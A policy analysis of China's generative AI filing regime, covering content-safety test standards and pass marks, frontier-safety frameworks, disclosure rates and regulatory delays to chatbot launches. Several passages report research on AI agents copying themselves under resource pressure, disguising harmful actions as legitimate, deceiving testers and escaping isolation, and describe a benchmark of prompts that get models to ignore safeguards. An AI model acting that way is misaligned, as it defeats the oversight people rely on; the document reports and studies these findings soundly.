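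TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Apple added a page for filing details to the system through which developers submit their apps. Under Apple's *View China mainland compliance information*, every developer with an app in the mainland store must declare whether it offers AI-generated content there. Those who answer yes must give the number and registered name of a filing. If the AI belongs to another company, they must also upload an authorisation from its owner, whose name must match the CAC's records. Apple keeps a new app out of the mainland store until it has verified the information, but still releases the app in the other countries the developer has chosen. Apps already in the store have until 31 January 2027.

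Apple also requires apps that distribute AI-generated content to prove they have had a security assessment, which is separate from the report in the CAC filing. Developers submit the assessment through the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, and Apple wants a screenshot showing that it passed. Huawei has a similar requirement for its own app store and directs questions about progress to the local internet regulator and the police. The assessment appears to come from the 2018 rules, which Huawei lists among its legal grounds. The company in Guangzhou can therefore be delayed again after the CAC has issued the filing number and before anyone can download the app. Bit Wise quotes a lawyer who thought companies would "inevitably be confused" by having more than one security assessment.

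The new page moves much of the checking from regulators to Apple, so the authorities can rely on the store to keep unfiled apps out instead of looking for them after they appear. Developers can still get around the check, because Apple relies first on what they declare and does not cover chatbots that people use through a website. Developers can also enter the number of either a large-model filing or an algorithm filing. One that has completed only the easier algorithm filing might therefore get its app into the store without officials having tested the model, unless Apple's reviewers ask for more.

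## Do the tests look for political content or for dangerous capabilities?

The filing's security assessment mainly tests for forbidden and unlawful content. The official list of 31 risks does not include help with biological weapons, cyberattack capabilities or loss of human control. TC260, the committee that wrote the list, has addressed those dangers since 2024, but mostly in separate guidance that companies can legally ignore when releasing a model.

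### The 31 risks

Companies preparing a filing in 2024 worked from TC260's technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The two documents list nearly identical risks.

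| Group | Risks | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
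| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Rights of individuals | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is no help to the user |

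Only three of the eight risks under socialist core values are explicitly political: subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism or threats to stability. Many other countries also restrict terrorist propaganda, incitement to ethnic hatred and some obscene material. Officials can apply "false and harmful information" and the catch-all for other prohibited content to political speech. Three to five of the 31 risks are therefore political, and judged only by the number of categories, this could look like a consumer-protection standard.

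The work companies must do is less evenly spread. They need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. The other groups have no keyword minimum. Companies also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the core-values and discrimination groups but only 20 for each of the rest. These minimums add up to 400 questions on core values, 450 on discrimination, and 280 on commerce, individual rights and reliability combined. Companies can choose the subjects of the remaining questions.

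A company can fill its whole question bank without including a request for help with a weapon, and nobody has to check whether the model's help would be useful to an attacker. Testers are free to include such requests, and one about a nerve agent could count as a question about terrorism, national security or another person's health.

### The pass marks

The two documents set almost the same pass marks. The table gives those of the 2025 standard.

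| Check | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

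For the two refusal tests, a company writes a bank of at least 500 forbidden questions and another of at least 500 permitted ones, then samples from them at random. The forbidden questions need only cover core values and discrimination. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

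The limit on refusing permitted questions keeps developers from passing by training a chatbot to refuse anything sensitive. Suppose a developer writes 500 permitted questions, including the minimum of 20 on China's political system and 20 on its history, and trains its chatbot to refuse both subjects. Those 40 questions make up 8% of the bank, so a sample of 300 will contain about 24 of them. The chatbot answers the rest and refuses 297 of 300 forbidden questions (99%), but it still fails because 24 refusals of permitted questions exceed the limit of 15. If the developer retrains it to answer the history questions, those refusals fall to about 12 (4%), and it passes.

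In that example the chatbot passes while refusing every question about the political system. The forbidden questions leave a similar gap. Only 20 of the 500 have to be about subversion, so a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model may wrongly answer 15. With a typical sample, a chatbot that answered every question inciting subversion could pass if it refused all the others. No Chinese official would accept such a chatbot, so the published percentages can't be the only thing keeping political content out. Much must depend on the tests that officials run themselves during the filing.

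Missing a pass mark does not automatically end an application. TC260-003 allows a company to report that it does not meet a requirement, explain why and set out a plan for meeting it. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from an online seller of translated standards, lists the 2025 version as a recommended standard, and the appendix of test methods is "for reference". But the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing and registration, so companies have little reason to treat it as optional.

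The rules are less strict for narrow services. A model for a specialised field can leave irrelevant subjects out of its permitted questions, as long as it refuses them. A tax assistant, for example, may decline to discuss history. A developer that can't get a general chatbot to discuss Chinese politics acceptably could therefore release a narrower service instead. This would be a form of release restraint that filing counts wouldn't show.

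### Does content control make the models worse?

The filing regime deliberately makes models worse at answering political questions. A model should refuse forbidden questions at least 95% of the time, even if it could have answered them well. It is harder to say whether the same training and filtering also make a model worse at mathematics, programming or translation.

In *AI in Chains*, a late 2023 essay for ChinaTalk, Qi predicted that censoring training data would impair models' performance by narrowing the wide range of data they need. She also cited an anonymous contributor to the newsletter who expected less "helpfulness and honesty". Her argument is plausible, but she offers no measurements, and she was writing about a draft of the requirements before companies had much experience with them.

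The final requirements are less restrictive than her argument suggests. A company must reject a data source, such as a website, if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter whatever it collects from other sources. It may use foreign data if it combines them reasonably with domestic data. The filtering also covers non-political content, because "illegal and unhealthy" includes 29 of the 31 risks, among them breaches of copyright and privacy. The 2025 standard omits TC260-003's rule against training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, a rule that could have excluded whole foreign sites if read strictly.

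A researcher would need to compare two versions of one model that differed only in content control to measure whether that control reduces general ability. Comparing a Chinese model with an American one can show which refuses more political questions, but not why one is better at programming, because the developers also differ in chips, money, data and staff. Refusal results also depend on whether the researcher tests a chatbot app or downloaded weights, since the app may add a moderation layer to the behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Officials can test a service with and without that layer, so they can tell more easily than outsiders which refusals come from the layer and which come from training.

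### Frontier safety in the official documents

TC260-003 had one sentence on frontier safety. It required providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They also had to focus on the danger that someone might use the technology to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test questions or pass mark for this requirement. The sentence was in the general provisions, outside the four chapters that a company's assessment had to cover, so applicants did not need to report on it.

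The 2025 standard has no equivalent sentence. TC260 may have left it out only because it had by then published a separate document on AI risks in general. Still, the text companies use for the filing now has less about dangerous capabilities than it did in 2024, although the models have become far more capable.

That separate document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September. The CAC arranged the release of version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during its annual cybersecurity week, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the first two versions. Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use and those affecting society indirectly. It mentioned that AI could help people gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in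 an extreme scenario, might develop self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs calls it a "toolbox" and compares it to a declaration, because it set out goals and principles but created no new law.

Version 2.0, from 15 September 2025, was more practical, with over 30 measures for the different stages of a system's life, such as ways to restore an earlier version of a model. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, it also treated catastrophic risks much more fully. The framework recommended keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations where people might lose control of a system. It also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. To address them, it proposed stronger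 assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. He is also listed as one of the main drafters of TC260-003. At least some of the people behind the content tests have therefore thought about catastrophic risk, so ignorance doesn't explain its absence from the 31 risks. A better explanation comes from Sheehan and Singer, who write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and did not expect this to change.

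TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026. According to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, it covers AI that repeatedly improves itself, deceives its testers, gets around its safeguards or escapes from an isolated test environment. It sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. That month *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the CAC itself had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

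A warning from the CAC carries more weight than one from a committee of experts, because the CAC decides which services can open. Despite the warning and the new framework, developers of frontier models still faced no mandatory test for dangerous capabilities in mid-October, according to SecurityLab. Not all official bodies consider the problem urgent. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*.

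One binding rule applies before the filing stage. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A committee could stop a dangerous project, but an institution's own committee can carry out the first review, and official institutes were still planning the standards for assessing the risks.

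| Document | Dangers from capable models | Does it bind a developer before release? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (2024) | One sentence on deception, self-replication, self-modification, malware and weapons | Applicants used it for the filing, but the assessment did not have to cover this sentence |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | No separate category | A recommended standard in law; officials use it for the filing |
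| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Weapons knowledge; AI beyond human control | No |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Fuller treatment of both, and misuse of open weights | No |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Self-improvement, deceiving testers, escaping isolation | No |
| CAC warnings (2026) | Loss of control; AI and biology | No compulsory test followed by mid-October 2026 |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Depends on the project | Yes, through an ethics committee, with no set test of capabilities |

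Guidance can become binding in China fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and that the plan's standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force within the following nine months. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But labelling is another form of content control, and the only sentence on frontier safety in the filing documents went from a weak requirement in 2024 to no requirement in 2025.

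### Nine releases out of 857

Of 857 model releases, only nine had a public risk assessment by the time of launch, according to a widely reported October 2026 figure from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. The figure seems to show that Chinese developers do little testing. Reuters reported the count, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the Reuters report.

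SemiAnalysis reviewed releases by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found that 31 releases (3.6%) had published safety results that it could match to a specific model. Nine (1.1%) had results at or before launch. According to SecurityLab, another 16 got them a median of 42 days after launch, and in one case 349 days after. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

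These figures measure what companies publish, and China Economic Review notes that companies may have tested in private. This is close to certain for many models, because filing requires a security assessment that includes content tests. Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all have filings, so they must have produced such results. SemiAnalysis accepted results on harmful answers and refusals as well as on dangerous capabilities, so a company could have improved its record by publishing its content tests. The regulator receives the assessment report, but the public does not, and neither standard requires a company to publish its scores.

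The study is more informative about dangerous capabilities, because the filing gives no reason to assume that companies hold unpublished results on them. Only four of the nine documents available at launch described how safely the model behaved, and SecurityLab reports that only three documents covered capabilities for cyberattacks or biological risks. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities. Among reasoning models, a newer and fast-developing type, 93% had no published results, so older releases alone don't explain the low total.

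Poor disclosure also occurs outside China. The AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at several universities, examined 30 leading AI agents built mainly in the United States and China. The developers of only four had published a formal safety document for the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The index covers selected products, while SemiAnalysis counted every release it found from nine companies, so comparing their figures can't show which country's developers disclose more.

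### Could content testing become safety testing?

Some observers expect China's work on content to help with frontier safety later, and Concordia AI comes close to this view in its comments on a guide to AI emergencies that TC260 published in September 2025. According to *AI Safety in China* #23, the guide deals mainly with illegal content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and does not mention loss of control. Concordia AI nonetheless expects the guide's procedures for grading and reporting incidents to build "institutional capacity that could be applied to frontier risks in the future". Concordia AI has since joined TC260's working group on AI safety, so it has a stake in this work, but it also knows the committee better than most outsiders.

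The filing already gives Chinese officials access to a model before launch and the power to keep a service offline, both of which a safety regulator would need. The Interim Measures are vague enough about the assessment that the government could probably add questions about pathogens or malware without changing the rules. The emergency guide interprets forbidden content broadly, listing an AI system that shares hacking techniques as an example of a content incident.

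China also has people who could test for dangerous capabilities. Fudan University and a Shanghai AI laboratory helped to draft TC260-003, and researchers at both have developed tests for much more serious dangers. The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which helped to draft both content standards, has done similar work on a smaller scale. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that the institute worked on a security benchmark with prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the 2025 standard.

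This overlap weakens the objection that safety testing needs entirely different staff. But the staff may not have learned to test for dangerous capabilities by testing for forbidden content, since the government may turn to the same few leading institutions whenever it needs AI expertise. The overlap also provides little evidence about the CAC's provincial offices, which would need to run any new tests or hire someone who could.

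A stronger objection is that the tests themselves are different. A refusal is usually a success in a content test, but someone measuring a dangerous capability has to get past refusals, because they may hide knowledge that a determined user could still extract. The pass marks are also too lenient for severe dangers. A model can pass the main content test with unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, whereas a single working answer about a biological weapon could be a disaster.

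Loss of control is even harder to study with a list of questions. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab put models to work as agents and created situations in which copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources. They checked separately whether each model recognised that something had to change, formed an intention to copy itself, made the copy and confirmed that it had achieved the aim. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

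A team at Fudan University likewise built a system that creates test environments with working files, databases and tools. They found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised harmful actions as legitimate. An official who reads a chatbot's answers one at a time would probably miss this.

An official with a test account can ask the model questions, but may not be able to run long experiments or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. The filing regime also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, though some dangers of advanced AI could arise first in those models.

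So far there is only modest evidence that the skills developers use to pass the content tests also help them manage frontier risks. In October 2025, more than two years after the filing began, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If some of those models also powered services with a filing, the content tests had not fixed the problem. In May 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring suggested that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if skill at training models to refuse carried over to dangerous requests but not to the behaviour of autonomous agents, though the monitoring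 can't show that the filing caused it.

Content testing is therefore most likely to help with misuse that relies on a model's answers, such as instructions for making malware. Officials could write the questions with expert help, send a failing model back for more training and delay the service in the meantime. They would need to set a higher pass mark and try more persistently to get around refusals. For deception, self-replication and loss of control, the filing mainly gives officials the legal power to delay a service, and most of the testing would have to be built separately.

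Some of that work has begun. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026. The committee has also proposed eight standards on AI agents, six of them for the next year or two, including one on testing and evaluating their security. The report behind these proposals concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Regulators could add an agent test to the filing, as they did with the content tests, but they would then have to decide how long the test should be allowed to delay a finished product.

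## Did the approval requirement delay the first Chinese chatbots in 2023?

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Baidu spent part of that time waiting for regulators, but the approval requirement can't account for the whole gap. In March, Ernie Bot was unfinished and expensive to run, and American companies were also keeping users on waiting lists in those months.

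### From debut to public opening

Chinese companies had reason to expect trouble over chatbots before any draft rules existed. ChatYuan, a chatbot from a Hangzhou company, opened on 3 February and announced six days later that it was suspending service for violating existing regulations, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'* recounts that ChatYuan had called the war in Ukraine a Russian war of aggression. The same article mentions reports that the authorities already wanted companies to notify regulators before offering anything like ChatGPT.

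| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since Ernie Bot's debut |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot and lets in invited users | 0 |
| 11 April | The CAC publishes the draft rules | 26 |
| 16 May | Baidu tells investors that it has applied for approval | 61 |
| 13 July | The government publishes the softer final rules | 119 |
| 1 August | Apple removes more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store | 138 |
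| 15 August | The Interim Measures take effect | 152 |
| 22 August | Baidu tells investors that it is still waiting | 159 |
| 31 August | Ernie Bot and other approved services open | 168 |

Baidu launched its chatbot cautiously. Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, spoke for about 30 minutes over slides and recordings instead of giving the usual live demonstration (Feng and Pan, 2023, *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*). Only people with an invitation code could try the chatbot, though Baidu promised wider access soon. Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 6.4% lower that day (Liu, 2023, *Baidu's Stock Slumps After Internet Firm Asks Users to Test ChatBot Ernie*).

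The public opening came much more suddenly. News of the approval broke at around 11 pm on 30 August, and Baidu immediately offered Ernie Bot for download, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), a translation of a 36kr report.

### Eight approvals or eleven?

The eight approvals in that report all went to organisations in Beijing or Shanghai. The five in Beijing were Baidu, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The three in Shanghai were the AI company SenseTime, the start-up MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

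Other press reports gave different numbers of approvals. TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* mentions three companies, The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* four, and Jiemian's *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* eleven. The first two reports look early and incomplete, since every company they name is among the eight.

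The counts of eight and eleven differ because the lower one includes only companies in Beijing and Shanghai. Dong (2023), a reporter for TechNode, cites a Beijing newspaper that added three companies based elsewhere: Huawei and Tencent in Shenzhen, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Hefei. Each provincial office of the CAC announces its own filings, so reporters could easily have learned of the Beijing and Shanghai approvals first. Eleven is therefore the better count for the whole first batch.

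Alibaba probably wasn't among the first companies approved. Dong cites a source at the company who said its chatbot had completed the filing, and NDTV's *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months*, written the following January, includes Alibaba in the first group. But Alibaba's cloud unit said on the day of the first approvals that it had applied and was waiting to launch, according to Fan (2023), in *AI-powered LLMs now open to public*. The company's public statement is better evidence than the source's claim or the later NDTV report.

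State research institutes thus went through the same approval as private companies. The Academy of Sciences had not yet introduced its service when it was approved, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023), so the public was not waiting on approval in that case.

### What companies did while they waited

For 168 days, Baidu had Ernie Bot on the market but closed to the general public. The waiting list reached about 1.2 million before the company stopped publishing the figure, according to The National.

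Business customers got access to Ernie Bot sooner. Baptista reported in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* that more than 120,000 companies had applied to test it by 27 March, and that Baidu had replaced a planned public launch of its industry version with a closed meeting for the first testers. By August, Li was telling investors that tens of thousands of cloud customers were testing the chatbot. Selling to businesses also drew less government scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg. Alibaba, for example, was building a similar assistant into its meeting and messaging apps.

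Baidu also added Ernie to existing products. It tested conversational answers in its search engine and a writing assistant in Wenku, a document-sharing service with over 100 million monthly users. People who tried the assistant doubled the time they spent on Wenku, Li said in August, according to AllMind's *BIDU Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, credits these additions with helping many Baidu products gain market share during the wait. Baidu still described both features as tests, so it had not yet offered them to most of its users. It launched a coding assistant to the public in June, which suggests that the hold applied mainly to the general chatbot.

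iFlytek took a bigger risk. It launched an app for its chatbot Spark on 29 June, but the app was among those that Apple removed on government orders on 1 August, as 9to5Mac (2023) and TechNode (2023) reported. A company could evidently get a chatbot into the app store that summer without an approval, but it couldn't count on keeping it there. Baidu had much more to lose from a forced withdrawal of its flagship product.

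### Evidence that regulators held up the release

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in May that any new technology needed official review before large-scale deployment, that Baidu had applied for that review, and that Ernie Bot would be released widely after "the green light", according to AlphaStreet's *Baidu Inc (BIDU) Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). On 22 August, a week after the Interim Measures took effect, he said that Baidu was still waiting for approval. An analyst asked whether the new rules meant that approval was imminent, and Li could not give a date.

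In May, Li presented the regulators' early involvement as good for Baidu because it would raise the barrier for new competitors, and he stressed the company's two decades of experience in managing search content. This makes his account more believable than a complaint would have been, since a company with a late product has a motive to blame its regulator. But Li also had reasons to stay on good terms with the people reviewing his product.

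The openings on 30 and 31 August are stronger evidence of a delay than anything Baidu said. SenseTime opened its services soon after Baidu, and ByteDance also made its chatbot available. These companies had started at different times and built different models, so it is very unlikely that they all finished at the same time. However, they had all just received approval. The timing shows that finished products were waiting at the end of August, but not how long they had been finished.

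The approval also moved Baidu's shares, which rose by as much as 4.8%. BNN Bloomberg quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who called the approval a "positive surprise". Investors would have had little reason to react if they had thought Baidu could open Ernie Bot to the public whenever it liked.

### Unfinished products and expensive answers

Ernie Bot was not ready for general release in March. Li admitted at the debut that it wasn't perfect and said Baidu was showing it because of demand, according to LBC's *Chinese tech firm Baidu unveils AI chatbot to rival ChatGPT* (2023). Baptista reported that Reuters tested the invite-only version and found factual errors. Baidu had upgraded it four times by mid-May and released a better underlying model, Ernie 3.5, before the end of June.

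Computing power probably limited Baidu more than quality did, since it could release a mediocre chatbot but not one that crashed under heavy traffic. In February, a surge of traffic crashed MOSS, a chatbot from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, within hours of its launch, according to Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023). American sanctions had also cut Chinese companies off from the best chips for training AI models.

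This constraint eased quickly, according to Baidu's figures. By mid-May, the company had cut the cost of running the model by nearly 90% and raised the number of queries it could answer per second almost tenfold since March. By August, the increase was more than thirtyfold. If Baidu expected gains this large, it had good reason to limit the number of users in March even without a regulator. By June, limited capacity is a much weaker explanation, though Baidu never said when it could have served the whole country.

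Some of its competitors had less ready to release. In March, before the CAC published its draft, Tencent's president described the company's chatbot as at a "very early development stage", according to KrASIA's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop*, and told reporters that Tencent would rather "do it right" than rush, as the South China Morning Post reported. ByteDance began testing its chatbot Doubao with outside users only on 17 August, two weeks before the approvals. Baichuan, a start-up founded that year, introduced its first language model in June.

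However, product quality and regulation are hard to separate completely. When an analyst asked in May how the draft rules would affect Baidu, Li said the company had to make sure the chatbot did not make things up on "important and sensitive topics", which was difficult with a model based on probabilities. Some of the work of finishing Ernie Bot was therefore done to satisfy the regulator. The version Reuters tested in March already avoided political questions, so Baidu had at least crude content controls from the start, but many more people would try to get around them once the chatbot was open to hundreds of millions of users.

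### How long American companies used waiting lists

Microsoft and Google also let users in gradually that spring, and neither needed government approval to open its chatbot in the United States. Microsoft (2023) introduced its chatbot version of the Bing search engine on 7 February as a limited preview with a waiting list. The list was gone by 5 May, according to *Say Goodbye to the Waitlist* (Torres, 2023). Google began letting people in the United States and Britain sign up for its chatbot Bard on 21 March (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). It dropped the waiting list on 10 May and opened Bard in over 180 countries and territories, according to BGR (2023).

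| Chatbot | First limited access | Waiting list ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 21 March | 10 May | 50 |
| Bing (Microsoft) | 7 February | By 5 May | At most 87 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March | 31 August | 168 |

Bard is the closer match for Ernie Bot because it also came from a search company, appeared five days after Baidu's chatbot and disappointed its first users. Even after Google ended the waiting list, people in the European Union and Canada had no access, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Bard waitlist is gone* (2023).

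Baidu would have opened Ernie Bot on 5 May if it had moved at Google's pace, or by 11 June at Microsoft's. These dates are probably somewhat early for Baidu, because the American companies could buy advanced chips freely and Microsoft was working with OpenAI, which already had a very popular chatbot. Still, a staged launch of normal length would have finished well before the end of August.

### Waiting in a protected market

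The wait would have hurt Baidu far more if Chinese users could have switched to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not officially offer it in China, and in February several apps that had provided access through the messaging service WeChat shut it off, according to Citizen Digital's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up*. Determined users could still get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), but a mass audience could not. Baidu's serious domestic competitors were other Chinese companies, which also needed approval.

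Demand was still strong when Ernie Bot opened. The app topped Apple's chart of free apps in China within 12 hours and had attracted more than 100 million users by December, according to Neowin's *China approved over 40 AI models for public use since August 2023*. Some of those people might have joined earlier if it had opened sooner, but few could have settled on a foreign chatbot in the meantime.

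Baidu did lose time in which it could have learned from more users. Li said on the day of the opening that access for hundreds of millions of people would bring in "massive valuable real-world human feedback" and let Baidu improve the model much faster. Invited users and business customers had provided some feedback since March, but on a much smaller scale.

Baidu also lost much of its head start. It had let outside users try a chatbot 154 days before ByteDance did, yet the two companies opened to the general public at the same time. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described fierce competition that threatened Baidu's early lead. Too much had happened by then to attribute that threat to the 2023 wait, but a rule that made everyone open together favored latecomers over Baidu, which had moved first.

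### How many days regulation can explain

The Interim Measures were not yet in force for most of the 168 days. The first approvals came just 15 days after the measures took effect, and by then Baidu had been waiting for more than three months. Much of the regulatory delay therefore came from the government working out its rules while applicants waited, rather than from companies struggling through a new procedure that began in August. No public record shows what officials did with Baidu's application between May and August, though they may well have been testing Ernie Bot all summer.

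Only the last nine days of the delay are hard to dispute, from 22 August, when Li said Baidu was still waiting for approval, to 31 August, when its chatbot opened to the public. The full 168 days are an implausible upper limit, because Baidu would have had to be ready to serve the whole country on the day it presented an imperfect chatbot with recorded demonstrations.

The approval requirement probably delayed Ernie Bot's public opening by two to four months, depending on when Baidu would otherwise have been ready. If Baidu would have taken 50 days to open, as Google did, the delay was 118 days. If it would have taken 87 days, as Microsoft did, the delay was 81 days. If it could not have opened before it had Ernie 3.5, which it unveiled by 30 June at the latest, the delay was still about 62 days. For Doubao, which ByteDance was still testing in the second half of August, the delay was probably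 two weeks at most.

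## Did filing slow Chinese services and models after 2023?

After 2023, filing probably delayed most new services by a few months at most, and there is little sign that it held back the capability of Chinese models. Companies completed 64 filings in the last four months of 2023 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The clearest case of a long delay since the first chatbots is that of an American company, Apple, which announced its AI features in June 2024 and had still not publicly released them to iPhone users in mainland China by early December 2026.

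### From 20 filings a month to more than 60

The totals below come from the CAC's announcements. Each monthly rate is an average since the previous date in the table, except the 2023 rate, which is an average since the first approvals on 31 August.

| Date | Completed filings | New filings per month | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
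| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 23 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 52 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 36 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 60 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 955 |

Companies completed 238 filings in 2024, about 20 a month, according to *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), a summary from the regulatory news service MLex. They completed another 446 in 2025, or 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The average rose to 40 a month in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 988, according to *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai. Since May 2026, the average has been above 60 a month.

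Filings grew unevenly. Companies completed 52 a month in the second half of 2025, but only 48 in January and February 2026 combined, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). 2025 also started slowly, as Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) implies 44 new filings from January to March, or about 15 a month. The Lunar New Year holiday falls early in the year, and officials may also hurry to clear applications before the year ends. A drop between two announcements is therefore weak evidence of a tougher policy.

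The CAC can now handle more filings than it could in 2024. One of Bit Wise's lawyers thought that year that it was struggling to keep up, but it has since tripled the number of filings it completes each month.

Local registrations have grown even faster, from 68 in May and June 2026 to 224 in September and October. Some of the registered applications may not be new, because the CAC's 2026 campaign against irregular AI applications gave companies that had skipped registration a reason to catch up. Some of the filings could also be late for the same reason.

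### What the totals leave out

The CAC lists only successful filings, so the queue could be growing even while the monthly totals set records. The lists also don't show how many companies gave up partway through, or never applied because they expected too much trouble.

The totals count services, many of which don't involve a new model. The 1,245 filings therefore don't mean that China has 1,245 competing models, and a rise in filings could come entirely from companies that adapt someone else's model. Mercedes-Benz, for example, completed a filing in November 2025 for a virtual assistant that uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Chinese video business Douyin, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The consultancy Trivium China argues in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* that the filing data can shed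 considerable light on the models and tools that China is developing. That seems right for questions such as which industries use the technology.

36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 137 of China's 305 large models had a filing and 168 did not, according to Bit Wise. Even if none of the 60 academic models had a filing, 108 of the other 245 models also lacked one. Some of their developers had presumably applied and were waiting. Others may have sold only to businesses or dropped models that had no prospects.

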